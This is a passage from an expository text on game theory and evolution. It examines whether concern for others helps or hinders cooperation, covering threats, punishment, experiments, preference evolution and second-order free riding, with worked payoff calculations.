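These results largely answer the objection that cooperation among selfish players is possible but unlikely, but they rest on favourable assumptions. The main simulations have no discounting, which removes impatience as an obstacle. Players can make mistakes as rarely as once in 10,000 rounds, far less often than in the experiment with a 1/8 error rate. New strategies are also biased towards extreme probabilities, each of which has a one-third chance of being almost 0 and a one-third chance of being almost 1. When Nowak removed this bias, the populations reached the best payoff in few of the games.

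A selfish player can also learn to cooperate by trial and error if the other player responds in the right way. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a repeated donation game in which b = 5 and c = 2. One player keeps a fixed strategy, while the other gradually adjusts its own to earn more. Against most fixed strategies, the learner does best by always defecting and earns a high payoff at its partner's expense, but against Tit-for-Tat it quickly learns to cooperate. A Tit-for-Tat player can suffer at most one more unanswered defection than it inflicts, so in a long game both players earn the same average payoff. The learner can therefore raise its own payoff only by raising its partner's.

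WSLS also leads the learner to full cooperation, but the process can be slow, and the WSLS player may lose payoff along the way. This fits the earlier condition, since c/(b − c) is 2/3 here. Cooperating with a WSLS player therefore yields a higher payoff than defecting in a long game, but by a smaller margin than with Tit-for-Tat. In both cases, altruism isn't needed because one player keeps to a fixed strategy. The example doesn't explain why a selfish player would adopt such a strategy and keep to it before the partner has learned anything.

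### When concern weakens the threat

If selfish players can cooperate because they fear retaliation, concern for others might do harm by making retaliation less likely. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists are open to exploitation and may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal, so they have difficulty enforcing agreements. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, an Oxford doctoral thesis in economics, finds that more altruistic people are less tempted to harm others, which favours cooperation. But they are also less willing to punish, and some punishments hurt them less, such as a fine whose proceeds go to people they care about. In Povey's model, the socially efficient equilibrium breaks down when altruism is just short of full concern for others.

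In Bernheim and Stark's own example, two people each have a good to share. If one keeps a fraction x of hers and the other keeps a fraction y of his, her material payoff is (x(1 − y))^(1/4), and his is the same with x and y exchanged. They do best if each keeps half. Selfish people would keep the maximum allowed, 99%, and get less than half of the best payoff. People with concern α keep 1/(1 + α). At α = 1/2 they keep two-thirds, which gives them 97% of the best payoff without any agreement, so they lose little if an agreement collapses. By the formulas for this game in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017), the lowest γ that sustains equal sharing is about 0.25 for selfish people, 0.33 at α = 0.1 and 0.39 at α = 1/2.

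In the prisoner's dilemma, the difficulty takes another form. Two GRIM players with equal concern for each other will cooperate if

γ ≥ (T − R − α(R − S))/(T − P − α(P − S)),

which falls as α rises. However, Alger and Weibull point out that the players must also be willing to carry out the threat. Once α exceeds the fear threshold, an altruist would rather cooperate with a defector than join in mutual defection, so GRIM is no longer credible. If α is also below the greed threshold, she still wants to exploit a cooperator. One of their examples has payoffs of 6, 0, 10 and 2 for R, S, T and P, which are simply the standard payoffs doubled. GRIM then fails for every α between 1/4 and 2/3, no matter how patient the players are. Their other example has payoffs of 8, 0, 10 and 4. There the greed threshold is only 1/4 and the fear threshold is 2/3, so altruists too weak to cooperate unprompted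 are still willing to punish, and GRIM works for them if they are patient enough.

Alger and Weibull restrict their analysis of the prisoner's dilemma to GRIM, but players who would not defect forever can make other threats. The natural one is to end the agreement to cooperate and play each later round as if it were the only one. The following example is a new calculation, not a result from any of these papers. Let R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 0.5. Selfish players need γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 0.5) ≈ 0.44 to sustain cooperation. The fear threshold is 1/9 and the greed threshold is 2/3, so with any α between them the single round is a game of chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each player cooperates with some probability p.

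At α = 0.4, mutual cooperation gives each player a utility of 4.2, and exploiting a cooperator gives 5. Cooperating with a defector gives 2, and mutual defection gives 0.7. A player is indifferent between her two choices when 4.2p + 2(1 − p) = 5p + 0.7(1 − p), so p is 0.62 and her expected utility is 3.36. If a defection returns both players to this equilibrium, cooperation requires

γ ≥ (5 − 4.2)/(5 − 3.36) = 0.49.

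Altruism has raised the required γ because it reduces the later loss from defecting by a larger proportion than the immediate gain. The gain falls from 2 for a selfish player to 0.8, a drop of 60%, while the loss in each later round falls from 2.5 to 0.84, a drop of 66%. At α = 0.6, the gain is only 0.2, but the later loss is only 0.15, so γ must be at least 0.57. From α = 2/3 upwards, neither player wants to exploit the other, so they need no threat to cooperate.

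There is another credible threat, however, because Chicken also has an equilibrium in which one player defects and the other cooperates. Suppose the players agree to cooperate, and that if one breaks the agreement, she will cooperate from then on while the other defects. Neither then gains by changing her choice. The punished player gets 2 by cooperating and would get 0.7 by defecting. Her partner gets 5 by defecting and would get 4.2 by cooperating. With this threat, cooperation at α = 0.4 requires only γ ≥ (5 − 4.2)/(5 − 2) = 0.27, well below the selfish requirement.

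| α | Lowest γ if both return to the symmetric equilibrium | Lowest γ if only the deviator suffers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | 0 |

For α below 1/9, the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, so both columns are the same. Above 1/9, altruism hinders cooperation only if the punishment falls on both players alike. A targeted punishment works better because the injured player benefits from it and so isn't reluctant to impose it. But she would also gain from accusing an innocent partner, so targeted punishment is risky when players can't see clearly who did what.

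The harm also depends on how bad mutual defection is. With the standard payoffs, where P is 1 instead of 0.5, selfish players need a γ of 0.5. Altruists who threaten to return to the symmetric equilibrium never need more than that, and at α = 1/2 they need only 0.43. In the donation game, altruism always makes GRIM easier to sustain. The fear and greed thresholds are both c/b, so anyone who is still tempted to exploit a cooperator is also willing to punish a defector. The requirement is then

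γ ≥ (c − αb)/(b − αc).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls from 0.33 for selfish players to 0.24 at α = 0.1 and 0.14 at α = 0.2, and reaches zero at α = 1/3. Bernheim and Stark's concern is therefore a good reason not to assume that altruism always helps, but it doesn't apply to every social dilemma.

Exploitation is a more serious problem when only one player is altruistic. In the example with P = 0.5, suppose a captain with α = 0.4 fishes beside a selfish one. In a single season, the selfish captain always overfishes. The altruist holds back, because this gives her a utility of 2, while overfishing too would give her 0.7. The selfish captain earns 5 and the altruist earns nothing. A threat to return to this outcome would not deter the selfish captain, because she would earn only 3 from mutual cooperation.

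Even so, an altruist who would never agree to defect forever may be willing to defect for one season if that restores cooperation. If both captains use WSLS, a defection leads to one season of mutual defection and then back to cooperation. The altruist gives up 1.3 in utility by defecting in that season instead of holding back, but she restores cooperation a season sooner, which is worth 3.5γ to her. She will punish if γ is above 0.37. The selfish captain needs more patience, with a γ of at least 0.8, before the threat of a single bad season outweighs the temptation to defect.

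### Punishment out of anger

People also punish when they have nothing to gain from it. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models a one-shot public goods game whose players are both altruistic and reciprocal. They value everybody's payoff to some extent, but value a person's payoff less, or even negatively, if that person contributes little. After seeing the contributions, players can give up some of their own payoff to punish others. Altruism makes players more willing to contribute, but it also makes them less hostile towards free riders, so a smaller contribution is enough to escape punishment.

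Over a middle range of altruism, members contribute exactly this minimum, and the whole group contributes less as altruism rises. For example, suppose each unit of contribution returns 0.2 to every member and the weight on reciprocity is 0.1. By Hwang and Bowles's formulas, members whose total weight on the others is 0.02 contribute 0.4 of the maximum. When that weight rises to 0.06, they contribute only 0.2, which is what selfish people would contribute if nobody punished. More altruism then raises contributions again, but so slowly that even a weight close to 1 leaves them just below 0.4. Altruism does harm over a wider range when members are more reciprocal.

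Hwang and Bowles cite some evidence that generous people do punish less. In a public goods experiment, American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Among Russian adults, those who contributed more punished low contributors less, after allowing for the size of the shortfall and personal characteristics. These are correlations, and the first is small. Hwang and Bowles also acknowledge that their result depends on why people punish. If altruists punish because they are angry on behalf of a free rider's victims, or to change the free rider's behaviour, more altruism could mean more punishment.

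### Do generous people cooperate more in repeated games?

The theory suggests that altruism should matter most when self-interest cannot sustain cooperation. Dreber and colleagues tested this by comparing how 278 people, mainly students in the Boston area, played repeated donation games with how much they later gave away. In the repeated games, c was 2 units and b was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the group. Each participant then played a dictator game, dividing $6 with a stranger who would take part later and could not respond. Forty-five percent of participants gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

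When b was 1.5 times c, so that always defecting was the only equilibrium, givers cooperated more than people who gave nothing, by about 16 percentage points in a regression. At the three higher ratios, where selfish players could sustain some cooperation, the estimated difference was about 4 points, which Dreber and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Cooperation was much more common at those ratios. In the last four games, 75–79% of opening moves were cooperative, compared with 54% at the lowest ratio. At the higher ratios, people who gave nothing were, if anything, slightly less likely than givers to use Always Defect. Most participants rated their own long-run earnings as a more important reason for cooperating than helping the other player or doing the right thing.

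There is little evidence that altruists are reluctant to punish. Givers were no more likely than others to overlook a partner's first defection. Some results suggested they returned to cooperation more readily after punishing, but this depended on the payoffs and on whether the researchers counted gifts or measured their size. The contrast between low and high ratios is also less certain than the headline result suggests. Only 72 people in three sessions played at the lowest ratio, and the difference between the two correlations was statistically significant only after controlling for personal characteristics.

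A later experiment strengthened the case by having the same 168 people play both short and long games. After each round, the chance of another was 1/8 in the short games and 7/8 in the long ones. GRIM needed a chance of at least 1/4 to sustain cooperation. Participants also played a dictator game before the repeated games and again afterwards. Giving in each dictator game predicted cooperation in the short games but not in the long ones.

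Both experiments paired people without regard to how generous they were, which may hide the effect of concern. A generous person who meets several defectors may soon stop cooperating, and a selfish one may cooperate because she expects to meet people who will reciprocate. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025), in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, therefore grouped participants by how generous they were. In experiments with 1,074 students, they first asked each participant how she would respond to a partner who had already cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma played once. They called the 44% who would cooperate prosocial and the rest selfish. Participants then played repeated games in groups that were all prosocial, all selfish or mixed. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 15 and c = 10, plus 10 for each player, so GRIM needed a γ of at least 0.67.

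| Cooperation in the first round of each game | Prosocial groups | Mixed groups | Selfish groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.6 | 72% | 35% | 18% |
| γ = 0.6, participants not told how groups were formed | 68% | 46% | 22% |
| γ = 0.8 | 85% | 67% | 40% |

Theory predicts the large gap between prosocial and selfish groups at γ = 0.6, where selfish players have no cooperative equilibrium. The gap at γ = 0.8 is more surprising, because self-interest could have sustained cooperation in every group, yet Always Defect accounted for about half of the play in selfish groups. One reason may be that players were unsure whether their partners would cooperate. With these payoffs and γ = 0.8, a selfish player choosing between GRIM and Always Defect should choose GRIM only if she thinks the other player is at least 50% likely to do the same.

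Kölle and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that social preferences matter even when selfish players could cooperate. The comparison is more direct than a correlation with gifts because the researchers controlled who played with whom. But they sorted people by their behaviour in almost the same game, so the groups may have differed in habits or understanding of the game as well as preferences. Prosocial and selfish participants scored almost equally on a reasoning test, so a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation. The prosocial participants were also more inclined to follow an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, which suggests that the sorting may partly reflect respect for norms.

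It is also unclear whether the prosocial participants were altruists in the sense of α. In a donation game, concern for the other player's payoff gives the same reason to cooperate with a defector as with a cooperator. Yet only 4% of participants would cooperate in both cases, while 40% would cooperate only with a cooperator. Dictator games measure generosity towards someone who has done nothing to earn it, whereas Kölle and colleagues measured willingness to return cooperation. People can be willing to return cooperation without being very generous in this sense. Since they are also willing to stop cooperating with a defector, their concern for others need not weaken the threat that keeps a selfish partner cooperating.

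## Can selection keep players who care about others?

An altruist accepts losses that other people avoid. If players with higher payoffs leave more children or attract more imitators, altruism should die out, just as cooperation does when a large, well-mixed population plays the one-round donation game.

Economists usually study this puzzle with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Individuals inherit their preferences through genes or upbringing. When two of them meet, each makes her best reply according to her own preferences, so they play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. Their material payoffs then determine how many successors inherit each preference. A captain who is delighted by her neighbour's good catch gets no extra successors for her delight, so her concern can survive only if it brings her more fish.

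### When players can see each other's preferences

Salahshour and Couzin use this approach in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. Each individual inherits a trait δ between 0 and 1 and maximises (1 − δ) times her own payoff plus δ times the other player's. A δ of 1/2 corresponds to α = 1. On this scale, the greed threshold is δ_C = (T − R)/(T − S) and the fear threshold is δ_D = (P − S)/(T − S). These two thresholds define four types of player.

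| Type | Value of δ | Reply to a cooperator | Reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | above both thresholds | cooperate | cooperate |
| Unconditional defector | below both thresholds | defect | defect |
| Conditional cooperator | above δ_C, below δ_D | cooperate | defect |
| Conditional defector | above δ_D, below δ_C | defect | cooperate |

The simulated populations had 10,000 members, all selfish at the start. Members met in random pairs, played once, and left offspring according to their material payoffs. Offspring inherited their parent's δ, except that one in a thousand got a random value instead. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, defectors took over when R was below 4, but cooperation rose to a high level when R was above 4, even though selfish players would still always defect.

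For example, when R = 4.5, δ_C is 0.1 and δ_D is 0.2, so a captain with δ = 0.15 is a conditional cooperator. If she meets a selfish captain, she expects him to overfish, and she prefers overfishing too (a utility of 1) to holding back (0.75). Both earn 1. If she meets a captain with δ = 0.3, she knows he will hold back whatever she does, and she prefers holding back (a utility of 4.5) to exploiting him (4.25). Both earn 4.5. The second captain's concern for others raises his own catch from 1 to 4.5 because it leads her to hold back.

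The next table shows the results of the same reasoning for every pairing of three types, with δ at 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Two conditional cooperators could settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Salahshour and Couzin assume that these players randomise, which here means cooperating half the time.

| Material payoff to | Meeting a defector | Meeting a conditional cooperator | Meeting an unconditional cooperator |
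|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Any type can be invaded by another once it is common. Conditional cooperators can enter a population of defectors because they lose nothing to defectors and do better with each other. Unconditional cooperators can then enter because they avoid the coordination failures that occur between conditional cooperators. But once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors earn 5 from them and spread again. The simulated populations cycled in this way, and all three types persisted.

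Conditional cooperators exist only if δ_C is below δ_D, which means R + P > T + S. When R is 3, the standard payoff, players with δ between the two thresholds are instead conditional defectors, who give way to selfish players and exploit altruists. Nobody then reciprocates visible concern for others, so selection removes it. In the donation game the two thresholds are equal, so there are no conditional cooperators and this mechanism can't help there either. Even when R is 4.1, only players with δ between 0.18 and 0.20 are conditional cooperators, yet the simulations produced a lot of cooperation.

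The results changed little when players interacted only with neighbours on a grid. In a stag hunt, unconditional cooperators took over. In chicken, if two players who would each rather exploit the other randomised their moves, the population settled just at the point where players always cooperate. If one of them reliably gave way instead, conditional defectors took over.

Selection can also favour spite when preferences are visible, as in a shared fishery example from Alger (2022), *Evolutionarily stable preferences*. A boat that fishes with effort x beside a boat with effort y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². Two selfish captains each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one captain instead subtracts half of her neighbour's earnings from her own when choosing her effort, she raises it to 4.52. Her selfish neighbour sees that she will fish hard and cuts his to 3.87, so she earns 16.02. Spiteful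 captains can therefore invade a selfish population, although two of them fishing together would earn only 14.8 each.

A captain who instead *adds* half of her neighbour's earnings does worse. By the same method, she cuts her effort to 3.45, which makes more fishing worthwhile for her neighbour. He raises his effort to 4.14, and she earns about 15.5. If each boat's effort made the other's more productive, she would work harder, the neighbour would respond by working harder too, and she would earn slightly more than a selfish captain among selfish captains. Alger also reviews a theorem by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel. It shows that in a broad class of games with finely adjustable choices, some other visible preference can always invade a selfish population, but it doesn't guarantee that this preference is kind.

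### When preferences are hidden or faked

All of these results require players to know each other's preferences. Salahshour and Couzin assume perfect information and suggest that this may be a fair approximation in small communities or where people have reputations. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates two effects of a social preference. The direct effect is on the player's own choice and tends to lower her payoff, while the indirect effect is on how her opponent reacts and can raise it. If nobody can see the preference, only the direct effect remains.

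Concern for others may persist if it has no influence on behaviour. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies conditional cooperators, who get a utility bonus from mutual cooperation. With the standard payoffs and a bonus of 3, such a player cooperates only if she thinks the other player will cooperate with a probability of at least 1/2. Suppose 60% of the population are conditional cooperators and all of them cooperate. They earn 1.8 on average, while selfish players earn 3.4, so the conditional cooperators' share falls. Once it drops below half, everyone defects and earns 1. Selection then stops acting against the conditional cooperators, and many may remain in the population. Theorists therefore describe selection under these conditions as only weakly favouring selfishness.

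In Ao and Wu's main model, conditional cooperators can prove their intentions by letting a "moral AI" act for them, which cannot defect and which the other side can recognise. This produces cooperation where hidden preferences alone could not. But selfish people also see the commitment and exploit it, so conditional cooperators become rarer until nobody uses the technology. The commitment protects its users only if they can refuse to deal with people who haven't made it, in which case there is an equilibrium where both types adopt it and earn the same.

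Visible signs of concern also attract imitators. A selfish captain who can pass for a caring one gets the other captain's restraint and overfishes anyway. Robson and Samuelson objected that theorists cannot assume such mimicry away, because the signals evolve as well. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, therefore let deception evolve alongside preferences. In their model, greater cognitive sophistication directly reduces an individual's fitness but gives them some chance of deceiving less sophisticated opponents about what they intend to do. When deception fails, or when both players are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences.

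Heller and Mohlin find that, in games with a suitable punishment, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This effective cost is the cost of extra sophistication divided by the chance of deceiving the least sophisticated opponents, taken at the level of sophistication where this ratio is lowest. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator gains 2, so if extra sophistication lets a player fool half of her opponents, it must cost more than 1 for mutual cooperation to be stable. When R is 4.5, the cost need only exceed 0.25.

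This partly answers the mimicry objection, since cooperation can survive some deception. But the result still relies on equally sophisticated players seeing each other's preferences perfectly. The preferences that survive also need not be altruistic, since any preference that leads people to cooperate with each other and punish outsiders could also survive.

### When altruists meet altruists

Altruists can also survive without being recognised if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, proves that some of this assortment is necessary in a large family of models. If groups form at random and their founders' reproductive success follows a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is a population of defectors. This is because a defector does better than a cooperator in any given group, and both are equally likely to join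 a group with many cooperators.

Some models of group selection seem to contradict this, but Bergstrom points out that one of them, which John Maynard Smith proposed in 1964, doesn't show altruism surviving a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two mice settle each haystack and their descendants breed there until harvest, when the survivors scatter and form new pairs at random. Aggressive mice eliminate timid ones from any haystack they share, but a haystack of timid mice produces more offspring overall. Suppose two aggressive founders leave 2 descendants each, and an aggressive founder paired with a timid one leaves 4. If two timid founders leave 3 each, the founders are playing a prisoner's dilemma, so aggression is always the better reply and the timid mice disappear. If two timid founders leave 5 each, the game is a stag hunt, in which timidity is the better reply to a timid partner, and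 timid mice can take over once they make up more than two-thirds of the population.

Lasting groups can change the founders' game in this way even if their descendants face a dilemma at every moment. In a public goods model by Cohen and Eshel, a group with even one selfish founder eventually becomes almost entirely selfish and grows slowly. If groups stay together long enough, a selfish founder in a group of altruists therefore leaves fewer descendants than an altruist would in its place. All-altruist and all-selfish populations are then both stable.

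Bergstrom's index of assortment is the difference in meeting rates that serves as r in Hamilton's rule. Cooperation therefore spreads in the donation game only if the index exceeds c/b, and in the public goods game with four players and M = 1.6 only if it exceeds 0.5. Both thresholds equal the level of concern for others, α, that a player needs to favor cooperation in a single encounter.

Families are the clearest source of assortment. If each child copies one parent at random, two siblings copy the same parent half the time. Otherwise they copy different parents, whose behaviour is unrelated if the parents paired up at random. A cooperator's probability of having a cooperating sibling therefore exceeds a defector's by exactly 1/2. Bergstrom's argument requires only that relatives resemble each other, so it applies to culture as well as genes.

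Alger and Weibull (2009), in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, find that siblings should evolve a concern for each other (α) lower than the 1/2 one might expect. In their model, each of two siblings chooses how hard to work. Harder work raises the chance of a good harvest, which a sibling may then share with the other. If effort were fixed, selection would lead to an α of 1/2. But a sibling who cares slightly less also works less, because being able to help matters less to her, and she can still count on help from her more caring sibling. This extra advantage pushes the stable level of altruism below 1/2.

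In Alger and Weibull's numerical simulations, stable altruism was generally weaker in harsher environments. There, a less caring sibling benefits more from slacking, and her more caring sibling works harder anyway. If siblings' levels of concern were unrelated, only selfishness would survive. Selection preserves some altruism, but much less than the full concern for each other that would leave siblings best off.

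Strangers can produce assortment by choosing their partners. With perfect information, cooperators would admit only cooperators to their groups and would reproduce faster. Bergstrom considers imperfect labels, which correctly identify most, but not all, cooperators and defectors. Everyone prefers a partner who looks cooperative, so people end up with partners who carry the same label. When defectors are rare, most people labelled as defectors are really cooperators, so a defector meets almost as many cooperators as anyone else does. The advantage of cooperating shrinks and defectors increase. When cooperators are rare, the cooperator label is equally uninformative. In the public goods game, this leads to a stable mixture of both types.

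Partner choice doesn't always favour generous preferences, however. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) extends the analysis to preferences that govern both how people play and whom they accept as partners. In that model, selfish preferences can fail to prevail, but so can preferences for the highest total payoff.

### When the payoffs evolve

Inherited traits can change a game's payoffs as well as players' preferences, for example if an animal shares more food with partners who help it hunt. Akçay and Roughgarden (2011), in *The Evolution of Payoff Matrices*, found that mutants who reward their partners for cooperating can invade a population playing the prisoner's dilemma. The resulting game resembles hawk–dove, also called chicken. For many mutations, the population keeps a stable mixture of genes, so different pairs play different games.

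A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how a player can profit from rewarding cooperation. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose a mutant automatically gives 1.2 to any partner who cooperates. A selfish partner now gains 0.2 by cooperating, so she does. The mutant receives 3 and gives away 1.2, for a profit of 1.8, while the rest of the population earns nothing. The mutant doesn't have to care about her partner. Her rewarding behavior must be inherited, though, because a selfish player who could choose would keep the 1.2 once her partner had cooperated.

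The partner also has to notice the reward and respond to it, or the mutant would gain nothing from being generous. Akçay and Roughgarden build this response into their model, where individuals adjust their behaviour quickly as they pursue their goals, and the genes behind the payoffs change slowly. *Providing incentives to cooperate can turn swords into plowshares*, a statement from NIMBioS, the research institute where Akçay worked, describes the condition as animals' ability to recognise their payoffs and react to incentives.

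Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, reached a much bleaker result. Cooperation became common when only strategies evolved, but collapsed when payoffs evolved too. Their players repeated the donation game indefinitely, using inherited strategies that depended on the previous round. Each player also had her own benefit B and cost C, which could mutate. In the main simulations, populations of 100 started with B = 3 and C = 1, and B rose by 1.25 for each unit increase in C.

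The collapse starts because cooperators benefit from higher stakes. Raising C from 1 to 5 raises B from 3 to 8, so the payoff from mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3. Selection among cooperators therefore favours the mutation. But the ratio of benefit to cost falls from 3 to 1.6, and fewer cooperative strategies can then resist defectors. WSLS, for instance, stops being secure when C reaches about 2.3, because B is then no more than twice C. Defectors eventually dominate, and average payoffs often fall even though the reward for mutual cooperation keeps rising.

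The two models differ in what a mutation does. Akçay and Roughgarden's successful mutants make cooperation more attractive to their partners, who respond by cooperating. Stewart and Plotkin's mutants raise the stakes for themselves, and their partners' strategies change only over generations, as the population copies successful players. Stewart and Plotkin also tied higher benefits to higher costs, and their result depends on this trade-off. When mutations raised benefits without raising costs, cooperation remained stable. When costs rose faster than benefits, or when players could set their opponents' benefits, cooperative strategies became more common. Cooperation still collapsed when payoff mutations were rarer than strategy mutations.

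Defection need not be permanent, even after cooperation collapses. Stewart and Plotkin also allowed mutations that let exploited cooperators recover part of the benefit they had lost. These mutations spread after the collapse and turned the game into Snowdrift, also known as chicken. Most of the population then alternated between cooperation and defection.

Selection can also produce a better outcome among animals that don't respond to incentives within their lifetimes. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) models animals that hunt in pairs, with payoffs that depend on both their behaviour and an inherited physical trait. Both change by mutation, but the trait changes more rarely. The game can evolve from a prisoner's dilemma through a hawk–dove game to a harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. This shows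 that selection can remove a dilemma among players who meet at random and have no concern for each other. The paper describes its model as a toy model, and it doesn't show how often real traits change payoffs in this direction.

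## Who bears the cost of rewarding and punishing?

Players can also change each other's payoffs without waiting for selection, by paying to reward or fine one another. In the public goods game with four players and M = 1.6, a player gains 0.6 from each token she keeps instead of contributing. If she expects to be fined more than 0.6 for each token she keeps, she earns more by contributing, even if she cares about nobody else.

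In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002), each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the target. Spending 0.2 therefore takes 0.6 from a free rider, which cancels the gain from keeping back one token. If the fine leads the free rider to contribute one more token in the next round, each of the other three players receives 0.4. The punisher then makes a profit of 0.2, so she may punish out of self-interest if the group stays together. But the other two players receive 0.4 without spending anything, so each of the three would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. If the group splits up after the round, the punisher gets nothing in return for the 0.2 she spent.

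Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and it attracts second-order free riders, who contribute but never punish. In a review of the research, *Punish or perish?* (2007), Sigmund explains how they can undermine cooperation. In a population of punishers nobody defects, so players who contribute without punishing earn just as much and can spread by chance. Whenever a few defectors appear, these second-order free riders earn more than the punishers. Eventually too few punishers remain to deter defectors, and cooperation collapses.

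Rewards raise the same problem, but their cost grows with the number of contributors, whereas a threat of punishment costs little once everyone contributes. If four players with 20 tokens each relied on rewards alone, every full contributor would have to receive at least 12 units each round.

### A group of ten agents

Dong and colleagues studied the second-order problem in a one-round game for ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a pool, which contributors and defectors share equally. An agent who stays out gets 1. The agents are reinforcement learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions to raise their own expected payoff.

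Without punishment, cooperation doesn't last. If all ten agents contribute, each earns 2, but an agent who defects while the other nine contribute earns 2.7. As defection spreads, the pool shrinks until, with three contributors and seven defectors, even the defectors earn only 0.9 and staying out is better. Once nearly everyone has left, contributing becomes worthwhile again, because a lone contributor keeps the whole pool of 3 and earns 2 after its contribution. The simulated agents repeated this cycle, staying close to the point where nobody takes part.

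Dong and colleagues then added punishers, who contribute and also fine others. Each punisher takes 0.2 from each target at a cost of 0.035 (the fine of 2 and the cost of 0.35, each divided by the ten agents). Punishers fine defectors and contributors who don't punish in the first version, but only defectors in the second. The table shows what the tenth agent earns when the other nine all behave the same way.

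| Tenth agent's choice | Nine contributors, no punishment | Nine punishers who fine all non-punishers | Nine punishers who fine only defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribute only | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Defect | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay out | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When punishers fine all non-punishers, the tenth agent does best by punishing too, so cooperation can last once punishers are common. Reaching that point is harder because, if the other nine agents are all either punishers or defectors, punishing is the best choice only when at least seven of them punish. Of the three runs that Dong and colleagues plotted, one settled on cooperation and the other two stayed in the old cycle.

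When punishers fine only defectors, contributing without punishing becomes at least as good as punishing. Both kinds of agent contribute 1, receive the same share of the pool and avoid fines, but the punisher also spends 0.035 on each defector. As long as any defectors remain, an agent can raise its expected payoff by punishing less often and contributing without punishing more often. Deterrence doesn't change this comparison, because each agent takes the others' present behaviour as given. Dong and colleagues found that cooperation then collapsed from every starting point.

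Their payoffs allow one exception. If defectors disappear completely, punishers and contributors earn the same, and defecting brings no advantage as long as each agent punishes with a probability of at least 0.39. Cooperation then breaks down only if agents still defect occasionally, as learners do when they try out different actions. Dong and colleagues also considered agents that anticipate how their fines will affect what others learn next. Whether punishing benefits these agents depends on how quickly the others learn.

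In the final version, agents who behave alike towards the pool also tend to punish alike. For example, if 30% of agents are punishers and 20% are contributors, each contributor becomes a punisher with probability 0.2. If contributors are in the majority, punishers become contributors instead. An agent's tendency to shift from contributing to punishing is then

−0.035 × (expected number of defectors among the others) ± 0.4 × (the agent's own probability of punishing or of contributing, whichever is smaller).

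The second term, the similarity term, is positive if the others punish more often than they merely contribute, and negative if less often. Suppose every agent punishes with probability 0.8, contributes with probability 0.1 and defects with probability 0.1. An agent then expects 0.9 defectors among the others, so the first term is about −0.03. The similarity term is +0.04, which outweighs the first and moves agents towards punishing. If the probabilities of punishing and contributing were swapped, both terms would favour contributing.

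The stronger the similarity effect, the more starting points lead to cooperation, up to about 40% of them. At the strength used here, the share stayed above 10% when Dong and colleagues changed any one of the main parameters by 20%. Without the effect, it was always zero. But the similarity term is part of the learning rule, not the payoffs. An agent without it would save the cost of punishing while still benefiting from everyone else's punishment. The model therefore shows how punishment can survive among agents who conform, but doesn't explain why self-interested agents would conform. (Dong and colleagues later give neural-network agents the same tendency in more complex games.) Sigmund makes the related point that human conformity helps preserve punishment where it is common but makes it harder for punishers to become established where they are rare.

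### Other ways to sustain punishment

Dong and colleagues took the idea of fining non-punishers from Fowler's (2005) evolutionary model in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*. Its punishers resemble the "moralists" in an earlier model by Boyd and Richerson (1992). In Fowler's model, anyone can opt out of the public good for a fixed payoff, which lets punishers spread. A punisher among defectors has to fine nearly everyone, but a punisher among people who have opted out has nobody to fine and earns more than they do. Fowler proves that a population of punishers is the only evolutionarily stable one if cooperation pays better than opting out and the fine exceeds the cost of contributing. If punishers detect only some defections, the expected fine must still exceed that cost. With a fine of 2 and a cost of 1, they need to detect more than half.

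Fowler concludes that punishers will always come to dominate, but a population won't necessarily reach that outcome just because it is the only stable one. His diagrams show cycles from some starting points, and two of the three runs by Dong and colleagues failed to escape them. Fowler's argument also depends on punishers fining contributors who don't punish. These fines can be very small, but punishers must also fine anyone who is too lenient towards non-punishers, or more lenient punishers could take over. Sigmund notes that experiments had found no evidence of such higher-order punishment.

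Another assumption is that nobody punishes contributors for contributing. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), punishment may no longer help cooperation in evolutionary models where players can punish anyone. When participation is optional, most of those who punish contributors have opted out, and their fines stop contributors from invading.

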